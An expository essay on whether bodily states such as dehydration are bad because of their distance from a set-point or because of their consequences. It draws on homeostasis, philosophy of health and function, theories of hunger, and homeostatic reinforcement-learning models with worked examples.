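# Why Starvation and Dehydration Are Bad for an Agent: Consequences or Distance from a Set-Point

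## The question and the terms used to state it

An animal becomes dehydrated when it loses more water than it takes in. Its blood grows more concentrated, its kidneys retain more water, it becomes thirsty, and if it finds nothing to drink, it eventually dies. Bhatia and Loewenstein, in *Drive States*, a psychology teaching text, call dehydration "a dangerous and potentially fatal state" and add that too much water can also do damage. Dehydration is clearly bad for the animal, but it is less clear why, and there are two main answers.

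A mammal's body keeps its water content near a particular level, its set-point. One answer is that dehydration is bad because the animal has fallen below that level, and the further it has fallen, the worse its state. The other answer is that dehydration is bad because of its consequences. A dehydrated animal is more likely to die soon, its organs work less well, and it may be too weak to walk to a river. On this second answer, being short of water would not be bad if it had no such effects.

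An agent is anything that senses its situation and acts on it, including animals, robots and simulated creatures. Its internal state is the current levels of its regulated variables, such as water, energy and temperature. A set-point is the target value of one of these variables, for example 37 °C for human body temperature. On the distance account, an internal state is bad because, and to the degree that, its variables are away from their set-points. On the consequence account, an internal state is bad because of its effects on the agent's later survival, organisation or ability to act, and a set-point matters only because it is the level at which those effects are best.

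The word "because" matters in both definitions. Supporters of either account can accept that a dehydrated animal is far from its set-point and that dehydration kills. They disagree about which of these facts makes dehydration bad, and they disagree in the same way about starvation and overheating.

### Thermostats and set-points

Homeostasis is the tendency of a living body to keep its internal conditions stable while conditions outside it change. The usual model for it is a thermostat. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 °C. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting and switches on the heater if the room is too cold. When the room reaches 20 °C, the heater goes off. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response opposes the change in the variable. *Homeostatic medicine* lists four parts for any such system: the variable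 itself (here, the room's temperature), a sensor (the thermometer), a comparator that checks the reading against the specified value (the thermostat's switch), and an effector that acts on the variable (the heater).

The device is old. Bechtel and Bich, in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace it to a water clock that Ktesibios designed in Alexandria in the second century BCE, in which a float opened a valve whenever the water dropped below the target level. They also give the equation that Hammel proposed in 1965 for the control of body heat:

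R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

R is the body's rate of metabolism, R₀ is its resting rate, T is the measured temperature and T_set is the set-point. The constant α determines how strongly the body responds. It is negative for heat production, so a drop in temperature raises metabolism. The response depends only on the gap between T and T_set and is proportional to it.

Human body temperature fluctuates within limits around a set-point of 37 °C, and the set-point itself can move, as Kuang and Naik (2026) stress in *How should we teach homeostasis?* Physiologists have not always found a part of the body that stores the target, as a thermostat's dial does. Bechtel and Bich report that some physiologists treat the set-point as a metaphor, a value that researchers infer by watching which level an animal defends. Whoever set the thermostat to 20 °C had a reason, presumably comfort, but nobody set the body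 to 37 °C. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* states that no one knows what the goals of homeostatic systems are, and that systems biologists tend to see homeostasis as an outcome more than a goal.

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 to mean the stability of the organism. A year earlier, he had observed that the body lets some variables move "to and fro within limits" and uses its more complex responses only when those variables pass the limits. According to Bechtel and Bich, the now standard picture of negative feedback towards a set-point came later, from the cyberneticists, who in the 1940s built a general theory of control in machines and animals.

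### An agent walking to water

Much of the modern work on the question uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, use a simulated honey badger that has tasks to complete and must drink at a lake to stay alive. A simpler version of this example is enough to introduce the terms.

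In this example, an agent moves along a straight path with a lake at one end. Its body holds up to 10 units of water, and its set-point is also 10. Each move uses one unit. At the lake it can drink, which brings its water back up to 10.

The agent's state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of two numbers, how many steps the agent is from the lake and how many units of water it has left. Only the second number is part of its internal state. A transition is the change from one state to the next. For example, if an agent three steps from the lake with four units of water takes a step, it is then two steps away with three units. Transitions can involve chance. For instance, the agent might slip on one move in five, staying where it is but still losing a unit of water.

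If the water runs out, the agent dies. Death is the standard example of an absorbing state, one that an agent cannot leave. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to the same state. The simulated agent in Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary* (2022) has a body built on this principle, and it ends up trapped unless it makes and carries out plans that meet its needs.

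Reward is the number a learning agent receives at each step and is built to accumulate. The value function assigns each state the total future reward the agent can expect from there. If the designer of the lake world gives the agent 1 for its first drink and 0 for everything else, the value of a state is the agent's chance of getting to the lake alive.

Most learning agents also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the usual formula, in which the agent maximises the expected value of

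R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where R(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9 and no slipping, a drink is worth 1 to an agent standing at the lake, 0.9 to an agent one step away, 0.81 at two steps and about 0.73 at three, provided that it has the water to make the trip.

Discounting, which gives earlier rewards and punishments more weight than later ones, can change which behaviour is best. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, compare an animal's internal state to an hour's hill walk between a fixed drop-off point and a fixed pickup point, where height stands for distance from the set-point. Each metre down counts as reward and each metre up as punishment. Without discounting, every route earns the same total because the start and end points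 are fixed, even if the walker spends most of the hour on a dangerous summit. With discounting, the best route goes straight down to the valley floor and stays there as long as possible.

### Equal distances and unequal consequences

The lake world also shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. If an agent slips on one move in five, its chance of reaching the lake alive is as follows.

| Water left | Distance from set-point | Chance from 3 steps away | Chance from 6 steps away |
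|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.5% | 58% |
| 7 | 3 | 98% | 26% |
| 6 | 4 | 94% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 51% | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 0% | 0% |

(With four units and three steps to go, for instance, the agent can afford no slips at all, so its chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8.)

In both columns, the chance of survival never rises as the distance grows. In real bodies, too, states far from a healthy target are usually dangerous. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, measure badness as "drive", a number that grows as the internal state moves away from its set-point. They cite an argument by Hulme and colleagues that drive has properties compatible with the survival curves that ecologists draw. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds that agents trained to reduce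 drive learn to avoid life-threatening deviations. So an experimenter who only deprives animals of water for longer and longer, and records how badly they do, will learn very little about which account is right.

The rows are more useful because they show that agents equally far from the set-point can face different consequences. Two agents with seven units are both three units short, yet one has a 98% chance of living and the other 26%. Similarly, in Ringstrom and Schrater's badger example, a level of hydration that is ample for a short trip can be fatal on an ambitious one.

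In the reverse case, the consequences are equal and the distances are unequal. Suppose that the agents no longer slip, and that two of them start three steps from the lake, one with nine units and the other with four. Both reach the lake and drink until they have ten units. Their later lives need not differ, although one started six times as far from its set-point as the other. Cannon's remark about limits suggests that such cases could be found in animals whose state varies within those limits, if that variation does the animal no harm. Some models include this idea. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) counts an animal as alive whenever its physiological state is inside a "viability zone", whether near the middle or close to the edge.

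Neither kind of case decides between the two accounts by itself. A supporter of the distance account can reply that the two agents with seven units are in equally bad bodily condition, and that the lake's location only makes one agent's prospects worse. A supporter of the consequence account has to say which consequences count and over what period. One candidate is empowerment, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. A dead agent has zero empowerment. But as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* notes, an agent that looks a short way ahead will generally act differently from one that looks far ahead, so empowerment does not give a single ranking of states until someone fixes the time horizon.

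Fever in real animals is a less clear example. A feverish animal is hotter than usual, and the heat may help it fight an infection, so fever looks like a deviation with good effects. Yoshida and colleagues still fit fever into a distance model, in which the rise in temperature adds to the deviation in the short run but reduces the total over time by helping to clear the infection. Other physiologists hold that the set-point itself has risen, in which case the feverish animal is not deviating at all. A clean test has to specify the set-point, and the period over which deviations add up, before anyone looks at the results.

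### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What makes dehydration bad is a separate question from how an animal detects it and from what objective a programmer should give an artificial agent. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Mammals detect changes in the concentration of their body fluids with nerve cells called osmoreceptors. According to Bourque (2008), these cells appear to produce a baseline signal at the set-point and to vary it with the direction and size of any departure. The signal therefore measures distance from the set-point, but this does not establish the distance account, because what a signal measures need not be what makes the condition bad. A fuel gauge, for example, measures the level in the tank, but an empty tank is a problem because the car stops.

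The signal can also differ from the body's state. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, a study of mice, starts by observing that most drinking changes too quickly for the composition of the blood to control it directly. Thirst seems to change before the body's condition does. Bhatia and Loewenstein describe the bad feeling of thirst as a stick and the pleasure of relieving it as a carrot, and both can motivate an animal to drink without accurately reflecting how much danger it is in. Researchers on the consequence side face the same gap. *Empowerment* (2013) distinguishes the hypothesis that organisms try to reach states of high empowerment from the stronger hypothesis that they compute empowerment, which would require an explanation of how they do it.

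In standard reinforcement learning, Yoshida and colleagues point out, the designer decides in advance what counts as reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which descends from the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of drive reduction, instead defines reward as a reduction in drive. Ringstrom and Schrater object that reward functions "lack a normative explanation", meaning that nothing in them explains why the rewarded things matter to the agent. Their agents maximise the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint such as staying alive. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes a system that conforms to human goals from one whose valuations rest on its own persistence, and a machine can be the first without being the second.

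A designer could accept the consequence account and still program the agent to reduce its distance from a set-point. The agent can compute that distance at every step from its own gauges, whereas estimating its chance of survival requires a forecast of the world around it. Another designer might accept the distance account for animals but see no reason to make a robot value its battery charge beyond what its work requires.

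## Philosophical arguments about what makes a bodily state bad

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. A similar question is whether a body temperature of 42 °C is bad for a person because the set-point is 37 °C, or whether the set-point is 37 °C because temperatures such as 42 °C do harm.

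Some medical targets seem to be based on evidence of harm. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse mentions a text that gives 95 mm Hg as the highest normal diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats). He suggests that this limit may have been chosen because illness and death are more common above it.

The evolutionary origin of a set-point does not by itself refute the distance account, because the reason a standard was set can differ from what makes something a breach of it. A council might set a speed limit of 50 km/h to prevent crashes, but a driver doing 60 on an empty road is speeding because they are over the limit, whether or not anyone is in danger. A supporter of the distance account can likewise accept that natural selection put the set-point for body temperature at 37 °C because animals survived better there, and still hold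 that an animal's state is bad today because its temperature differs from that set-point.

### Three test cases and a regress

To choose between the accounts, one needs cases in which the gap and the harm come apart. The three below are thought experiments.

Distance from a set-point is not enough to make a state bad for the system in that state. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 12 °C is eight degrees from its set-point, but nothing is bad for the thermostat, although the people in the room may be cold. The same would be true if the temperature were the thermostat's own rather than the room's. An engineer could put the heater and the thermometer inside the thermostat's casing, and a cold casing would still not be bad for it.

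*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a related difficulty for the free energy principle, a theory on which organisms stay in the states expected of their kind by minimising a mathematical quantity called free energy. The difficulty is that the same mathematics also fits pendulums and Watt governors, the devices that kept steam engines at a steady speed. The paper defends the principle but traces an organism's values to something other than the principle, namely the organism's need to keep itself going.

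A supporter of the distance account can reply that a thermostat's set-point is not its own, since somebody else set it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, call standards of this kind derived. A coffee machine counts as broken only relative to what its makers or users want from it, and the same machine can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. The reply is reasonable, but it needs an explanation of what makes a set-point an animal's own. It is not enough that nobody chose the set-point, because that would also be true of a thermostat that lightning had jammed at 20 °C. If the set-point is the animal's own because the animal needs that level to stay alive, the explanation relies on the consequence account. If it is the animal's own because the animal suffers away from it, then the suffering seems to be what makes the state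 bad.

Suppose a disease alters a mammal's brain so that its body regulates itself toward a temperature high enough to kill it within hours. The animal shivers until it reaches that temperature, and its distance from its set-point is then zero. The distance account implies that this temperature is the best one for the animal, and that a vet who cooled the animal to a safe level would be making things worse.

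A supporter could answer that the true set-point is still the old, safe one. But then a set-point is the level a body ought to defend rather than the one it does defend, and the supporter has to explain why it ought to defend that level. The obvious explanation is that the animal lives longer there. Alternatively, the supporter could count future deviations along with present ones, as in the distance model of fever. The overheated animal's blood chemistry will soon go wrong, so its total deviation over the next day is large. This correctly counts the temperature as bad, but it does so because of what the temperature leads to.

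A milder version of this case is real. *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (Matthen, 2023) describes how the body defends a set quantity of fat, which differs from person to person and tends to drift upwards. Ozempic makes people feel full by mimicking the body's own appetite hormones. Some people think it treats a dangerous illness by overriding a set-point that is too high, while others think it is a vanity drug that disregards users' natural set-point. Anyone who thinks a set-point can be too high is judging it by some other standard, which is hard to do if the set-point is itself the standard for what makes a bodily state bad.

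The consequence account holds that a state is bad only through its later effects, so it has trouble with a badly thirsty patient who will die tomorrow whatever anyone does. The thirst is clearly bad for this patient, and a nurse who brings a glass of water does some good. But drinking will not prolong the patient's life, and the thirst has very little time to cause other harm.

One reply is that even with a day to live, water might let the patient think clearly and talk to family. That is true, but the reply weakens as the time gets shorter. A patient with a minute to live has almost no future to protect, yet the thirst seems no less bad. Another reply is that dehydration usually does harm, but it is hard to see why harm to other people at other times should make this patient's state bad now. I think many consequence theorists would say a better reply is that the thirst is bad but the shortage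 of water is not. This separates the feeling from the bodily state without explaining why the feeling is bad.

The distance account is more plausible for a patient whose body is short of water. But Matthen points out that thirst has many triggers besides a shortage, including eating, stress, company and the time of day. A dying person with a normal amount of water in their body could be just as thirsty, and the thirst would seem just as bad.

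Explaining why dehydration is bad by its consequences also leads to a regress. One might say that dehydration is bad because it stops the kidneys from working, that this is bad because the animal may die, and that death is bad because the animal loses the organisation that made it a living thing. But the badness of losing organisation also needs explaining, since a sandcastle loses its organisation when the tide comes in and nobody thinks this is bad for the sandcastle.

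The regress does not favour the distance account, which stops explaining even earlier, at the claim that the animal is away from its set-point. Every explanation of badness has to stop somewhere. The dispute is about which stopping point is least arbitrary, and philosophers of medicine and biology have proposed several.

### Typical function and the capacity to adapt

Boorse proposes that health is normal functioning. A body part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes to survival and reproduction within a reference class (an age group of one sex of a species). An animal is healthy if each part is ready to perform its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces a part's ability to perform a normal function below typical efficiency.

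Boorse used "disease" broadly. The American Medical Association's list, which he treated as a guide, included gunshot wounds, drowning and inanition, which is exhaustion from lack of food. He later replaced "disease" with "pathological condition" (Boorse 2024).

On Boorse's theory, dehydration is pathological if it makes organs work less well than is typical. Distance from a target is not part of the definition. Boorse rejects homeostasis as a general model of health because perception, movement, growth and reproduction all upset the body's equilibrium, and because deafness and sterility are not failures to keep a variable steady. He adds that it is at least as true that equilibrium serves perception and the other activities as that they serve equilibrium.

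That puts Boorse nearer to the consequence account, but he distinguishes being unhealthy from being likely to become so. An appendix can lead to appendicitis, but a person with one is no less healthy until appendicitis develops. Lucrezia Borgia supposedly built up a tolerance for arsenic by taking gradually larger doses, then shared poisoned dinners with her enemies. Boorse writes that the tolerance was not in itself a gain in health, although it left her healthier than her enemies after the meal. He argues that if everything that could cause disease were a disease, everything would be one, because anything can cause anything in some environment.

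Boorse's judgements are about types of condition and don't refer to a particular environment. He would therefore presumably say that the two agents in the lake world with equal water but unequal chances of survival are equally healthy, although one will probably die. Hausman (2014), who defends a revised version of the theory, makes the environment explicit by assessing each part's efficiency in a benchmark environment.

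Boorse does not claim that disease is always bad. Cowpox could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight is an advantage if it keeps a person out of the infantry. He regards health as a matter of biological fact, free of values. Under Jerome Wakefield's rival theory, a dysfunction is a disorder only if it is also harmful. So even if Boorse is right about which states are pathological, it takes a further argument to show that they are bad.

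Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, disputes that the facts alone determine who is healthy, because the answer depends on the choice of reference class. A man who has gone two days without water is functioning badly compared with other adults of his age and sex, but he may be typical of men who have gone that long without water. Boorse has a reason to prefer the wider class, since it matches medical practice, but Kingma challenges him to justify the choice without already assuming which people are healthy.

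The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem (2008) takes a quite different view in his essay *The Normal and the Pathological*, which first appeared in French decades before Boorse's paper. He denies that an unusual pulse, blood pressure or metabolic rate is pathological in itself. It becomes pathological when the organism can no longer cope with its surroundings, and it is very hard to predict exactly when that will happen. A sick organism still has norms, but worse ones. It has to live in what Canguilhem, following the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, calls a "shrunken" environment, because it cannot meet the demands of a larger one.

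For Canguilhem, health is the capacity to tolerate changes in one's norms and to establish a new physiological order after a crisis. He calls it "the luxury of being able to fall ill and recover". If two people both have a temperature of 37 °C on a mild day but only one could get through a heatwave, only that one is fully healthy on this view, even though both are the same distance from the set-point. They differ in how much could happen to them without disaster, and empowerment is one way to quantify something similar.

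One objection is that "coping" and "worse" are matters of opinion. Canguilhem replies that the reaction against disease is subjective but universal, citing the existence of medicine in every human society. This shows that people everywhere mind being ill, but not what makes illness bad for an animal or a cell that has no opinion about it. Soto and Sonnenschein (2023), in *Georges Canguilhem, the Health-Disease Transition*, nevertheless argue that biologists should adopt his idea that organisms create their own norms.

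### Functions that come from natural selection

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander derive norms from evolutionary history instead of the statistics Boorse uses. On their selected-effect accounts, a trait's function is whatever it did in ancestors that caused natural selection to favour it, and a trait is defective when it fails to do that. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but they spread because they pumped blood, so failing to pump is a defect in a heart and being silent is not.

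On this view, the set-point is 37 °C because animals that defended that temperature left more descendants. An animal that defends a lethal temperature has a faulty regulator, even if it holds that temperature successfully. However, the consequences that matter are those for the animal's ancestors, which can differ from those for the animal itself.

Matthen suggests that the human inclination to eat rich food whenever it was available served people well when food was scarce, but can lead to unhealthy obesity where food is plentiful. On a selected-effect account, such an appetite may be working exactly as it should while it harms the person who has it, so the account's norm for appetite is no longer a guide to what is good for the eater.

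The opposite problem arises for a creature with no ancestors. Imagine that a freak accident assembles an exact duplicate of a healthy dog out of loose molecules. (Philosophers call the human version of this case Swampman.) The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so none of its organs has a selected function. Without water, its kidneys would fail just as any dog's would, and it is hard to believe that this would be bad for an ordinary dog but not for the duplicate.

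Barandiaran and Egbert set out an alternative in which selection favoured a trait because it was already useful to a living system. On this view, the usefulness comes from how the system is organised now rather than from past selection.

### Norms that come from staying alive

A living body decays unless it continually repairs and renews itself. According to Christensen and Bickhard, whose work Barandiaran and Egbert summarise, biological norms come from this need. An organism has to act to stay far from equilibrium with its surroundings, whereas a rock can last for millions of years without doing anything. Hans Jonas concluded that continuing to exist is an organism's intrinsic goal.

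Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use the idea to define function. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body going, and the body maintains the heart. On their account, functions are causal relations that form a closed loop of this kind. They hold that the loop explains why the heart exists and identifies, without an arbitrary choice, what the heart is supposed to do. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, consider functions that span generations, where a trait helps to maintain an organisation that extends beyond one individual.

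However, if the only norm is to stay alive, it is not clear why a mildly dehydrated animal is worse off than a well-watered one, since both are alive. Barrett makes this criticism of early enactive theory, which explains minds through the self-maintenance of living things. Under that theory, all states that meet the conditions for survival had equal value.

Ezequiel Di Paolo tries to fix this with his notion of adaptivity. When an adaptive system nears the boundary beyond which it would die, it can distinguish changes that carry it towards death from changes that carry it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. A thirsty animal does this when it heads for a river. Barandiaran and Egbert object that the definition doesn't specify how near the boundary the system must be, or how to measure its tendency to move towards or away from death.

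They therefore built a mathematical model of a very simple cell. Let [A] be the concentration of the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism and [F] the concentration of food. The metabolism uses food to make more of itself, the reaction also runs backwards, and the chemicals decay:

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The left-hand side is the rate at which [A] changes. The constants k_b, k_f and k_d set the speeds of the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the decay. Barandiaran and Egbert give k_b the value 0.45 and give k_f and k_d the value 1.

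With [F] held at 1.4, [A] stops changing at three levels: 0 (death), about 1.76 and about 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 ends up at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 runs down to 0. If [F] is less than about 1.09, 0 is the only such level, and the cell dies however much [A] it has.

The reaction rates produce the level of 7.57, which resembles a set-point, although nothing in the cell stores it or compares anything with it. Distance from this level is a poor measure of danger, because a cell at 1.5 is about 6 units away and dies, while a cell at 20 is more than 12 units away and returns to 7.57 without help. The danger also depends on the cell's surroundings, as it did in the lake world. With [F] at 1.4, a cell at 2 recovers, but with [F] at 1.2, the dividing line between death and recovery rises to about 2.37, so the same cell dies unless it finds more food.

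Barandiaran and Egbert call a cell precarious when it is heading for death but could still recover if conditions changed. For each precarious state, they work out the smallest constant increase in food that would save the cell in time, and they call the resulting map the normative field. On this account, a state is worse the more extra food the cell needs to escape it, so badness comes in degrees without a set-point.

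The field covers only precarious states, so Barrett's complaint still partly applies. With [F] at 1.4, cells at 2 and at 7.57 are both safe. But if [F] then fell to 1.2 and stayed there, the first would die and the second would settle at about 5.63. Canguilhem would have a reason to call the second cell healthier even before the food ran short, because it can survive a drop in food that would kill the first.

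Barandiaran and Egbert call the region below the precarious states the terminal region, where a cell is still alive but certain to die. Its membrane might let food in too slowly to save it. No possible increase in food would be enough, so the normative field assigns no value there. The thirsty patient who will die tomorrow is in a similar position. Barandiaran and Egbert do not apply their model to dying people, but anyone who took the field as a complete theory of badness could not say whether it would be better or worse for the patient to get a drink.

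The regress and the thermostat problem also arise for the consequence account. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) objects that autocatalysis, in which a chemical helps to produce more of itself, meets the defining features of a self-producing system but has no purposes. The model cell is autocatalytic. If a low [A] is not bad for a chemical reaction in a beaker, it is unclear why the same equation should describe something bad once a membrane surrounds the reaction.

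The same article argues that organisational theories cannot identify who ultimately benefits. A human body contains cells that destroy themselves when they are damaged or no longer needed. Their loss of organisation helps the body keep its own. Whether such a death is bad depends on whether it is judged from the standpoint of the cell or the body. Both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance gives no basis for choosing between them.

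A supporter can answer that a beaker of chemicals does not regulate itself as Di Paolo requires, and that the body, unlike the cell, finds food and avoids danger. These differences are real and narrow the range of things that can be well or badly off, but they do not explain why regulation would make the end of a process a misfortune.

Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, argues that theories based on selection and theories based on self-maintenance share a further weakness. The same event belongs to many types, some broader than others. A kidney that retains water on a dry day is also responding to a hormone and responding to drought, and under these theories, how well it is working may depend on which description is used. Winning proposes that the system must have its own perspective, which in the simplest cases means internal mechanisms that monitor performance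 and respond to failures. Even parts of cells have such mechanisms, so a perspective in this sense does not require a mind.

### Hunger, thirst and feeling bad

A third candidate is that a bodily state is bad because it feels bad. This gives the expected answer for the thermostat, which feels nothing, and for the dying patient, whose thirst is bad however little time remains. But the animal that defends a lethal temperature may be comfortable as it dies, and this view would then imply that its state is not bad. Illness often goes unfelt too. Boorse lists tuberculosis, diabetes and several kinds of heart disease among the conditions that doctors find in people with no symptoms. Conversely, teething and childbirth hurt although nothing has gone wrong. So a bodily state can be bad without feeling bad, though feeling bad could be a separate way of being bad.

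If feelings were simply measurements of distance from a set-point, the distance account would cover them as well as bodily states. On this view, thirst is the conscious form of an error signal, the gap between the body's water and its set-point. One argument for the view is its simplicity. Comparing an input with a target is about the least a control system can do, so anyone who thinks feelings involve more should explain why that comparison would not be enough.

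Matthen argues that hunger serves a forward-looking strategy for keeping stored energy at a healthy level over time, and does not measure the current distance from that level. It arises at regular mealtimes, at the smell of good food, in company, and even when people wrongly believe that they ate little at their last meal. It also stops too early to measure the body's energy, because food takes a long time to digest. An animal that ate until its stores were full would eat for hours and take in far too much.

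Matthen reinterprets some older findings along these lines. Goldman, Jaffa and Schachter reported in 1968 that slimmer aircrew wanted to eat when they landed after a long westbound flight, but heavier colleagues did not, because it was not mealtime locally. Schachter concluded that overweight people have trouble distinguishing hunger from outside cues. Matthen suggests instead that the heavier crew relied on a mixture of cues, a strategy that would have worked well where food was hard to find. Later researchers have criticised Schachter's work, mainly as an explanation of obesity. Matthen's evolutionary story is plausible, but he does not test it.

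Matthen's main claim is that hunger is an underived desire to eat. A derived desire depends on another one, as when someone wants an umbrella because they want to stay dry. A hungry dog just wants the food, and does not eat to restore its energy balance, which it knows nothing about. Tim Schroeder holds instead that hunger derives from a standing desire to keep energy at its set-point, and he attributes this desire to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Matthen replies that if Schroeder were right, the return to the set-point would be the reward that animals learn from. But food itself seems to be the reward, since blood sugar rises only later.

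If Matthen is right about hunger, then what an animal wants, what its body needs and how far it is from its set-point can all differ. His theory does not explain why hunger is bad, and he denies that it always is, since being hungry before a feast can be pleasant. He does offer a reason to eat that depends neither on a deviation from the set-point nor on the eater's future, and the dying patient's reason to drink might be similar.

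In *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, Kononova (2025) examines what states such as hunger, thirst, pain, itch and nausea represent. Kononova finds that these states involve a sensation in the body, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and a push towards some action. One theory is that they inform us about changes in the body, so that thirst would mean roughly "you are low on water". Kononova objects that information alone does not explain why thirst moves anyone to drink. Another theory is that they are commands, such as "drink", but this does not explain why they also feel like something happening in the body.

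The two theories can be combined by saying that a state such as hunger both describes and directs. Philosophers call such a state a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. Kononova argues that this combination keeps the problems of both theories and adds some of its own. She suggests that the states have several layers of content, but only sketches how the layers fit together. Matthen disagrees, because he thinks that hunger is purely a desire and that stomach pangs merely accompany it. On either view, the unpleasantness of thirst is more than a measurement of the body's condition.

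Steven Byrnes makes a more general case in his review of *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of essays that treats emotions as error signals and happiness as the correction of an error. He looks at a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help produce hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect pain tolerance and heat production as well as the desire to eat. Byrnes writes that this is certainly feedback, but that it is hard to identify a set-point or anything that compares the body's state with one.

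Byrnes also thinks that the theory becomes empty if its supporters stretch it to fit every pleasure. The relief from emptying a full bladder is easy to describe as the correction of an error, but describing the enjoyment of a fine view this way requires supposing that the viewer had a shortage of fine views. He prefers to call pleasure a brain signal that something good is happening, and treats the correction of an imbalance as one important case. This account avoids the strained examples, but it assumes that some things are good, so it cannot explain what makes them good.

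### Where argument runs out

A thermostat can be far from its set-point without being in a bad state, so distance from a set-point does not by itself make a state bad. No experiment on animals could change that conclusion. A set-point can also be lethal to the creature that has it, which shows that a target can itself be bad. A supporter of the distance account can still apply it to creatures whose targets are sound, but must then say what makes a target sound, and most of the available answers involve survival, function or suffering.

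Thought experiments help much less in choosing among those answers. The case of the dying patient persuades people who already think suffering matters apart from its effects, but someone who cares only about biological function can call it irrelevant to the body's condition. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces a related disagreement back to Immanuel Kant, who treated purposes in living things as a rule for how we study them, whereas organisational theorists want to find those purposes in nature itself. On Kant's view, the regress about organisation would end with the biologist, who needs to think of a kidney as having a purpose in order to understand it.

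Argument also cannot determine what bodies and brains do. For instance, natural selection might have put a set-point at a level other than the one that is best for survival. Only observation can show whether animals change the levels they defend when their circumstances change. A philosopher who says that dehydration is bad because of its later effects still needs a formula to say how much worse it is to be three units short than two, or how to weigh a small risk of death today against a larger one next month.

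## Models that measure badness as distance from a target

Clark Hull built his theory of drive reduction around the distance account in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). For Hull, a need is a departure from the body's best state, such as a shortage of water. The need produces a drive, which makes the animal act, and anything that reduces the drive rewards the action that led to it. A hungry rat that presses a lever, gets a pellet and becomes less hungry will press the lever more often. According to Keramati and Gutkin, this was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

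Several facts counted against Hull's theory. Animals often eat and drink before they are short of anything. Money can be rewarding, and so can a light that comes on before food, although neither reduces a need by itself. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk that goes straight into the stomach. The theory also leaves out a step, because a rat can know it is thirsty without knowing where to find water.

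In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin combined Hull's drive with reinforcement learning. Their agent is rewarded for reducing drive and learns which actions and signals lead to that reward later. A light that predicts food becomes valuable because the food will reduce drive, and an animal may drink early to prevent a shortage. To explain the rats and the milk, they later suggested that animals estimate a food's effect on the body from its taste and smell, so milk that a rat never tastes seems to be worth nothing.

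### The shape of the drive

The theory measures drive with this formula:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the whole internal state, h is the level of one variable in it, and h* is that variable's set-point. The formula calculates the drive by taking the absolute difference between h and h* for each variable, raising it to the power n, adding up the results and taking the m-th root. The modeller chooses n and m. The reward for a meal, a drink or anything else is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

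If n is 4, m is 2 and food is the only variable, the drive is the square of the gap. An animal five units short of food has a drive of 25. Eating one unit lowers its drive to 16, for a reward of 9. For an animal two units short, eating one unit lowers the drive from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3, a third as large. For an animal already at its set-point, eating one unit raises the drive from 0 to 1, which is a punishment.

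With one variable, the drive is the gap raised to the power n/m, so only the ratio of n to m matters. The table shows what different ratios imply.

| n/m | One unit of food, 5 short | One unit of food, 2 short | Two units for certain, 4 short | Even chance of four units or none, 4 short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 |

(The last four columns give the expected reward.)

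If n is larger than m, the drive is convex, so each further unit of shortage adds more to it than the last. A hungrier agent then values food more, and the agent prefers two certain units of food to a gamble that averages two. If n equals m, hunger doesn't change how much the agent values food. If n is smaller than m, a hungrier agent values food less and the agent prefers the gamble, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

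The 2014 paper requires n > m > 1, which makes the drive convex. The 2011 paper gives the same formula but requires m > n > 2, which makes a one-variable drive concave. The 2011 condition looks like a mistake, since the behaviour that paper describes depends on convexity. Yoshida and colleagues require m > n > 1, but they swap the two letters, so their condition agrees with the 2014 one.

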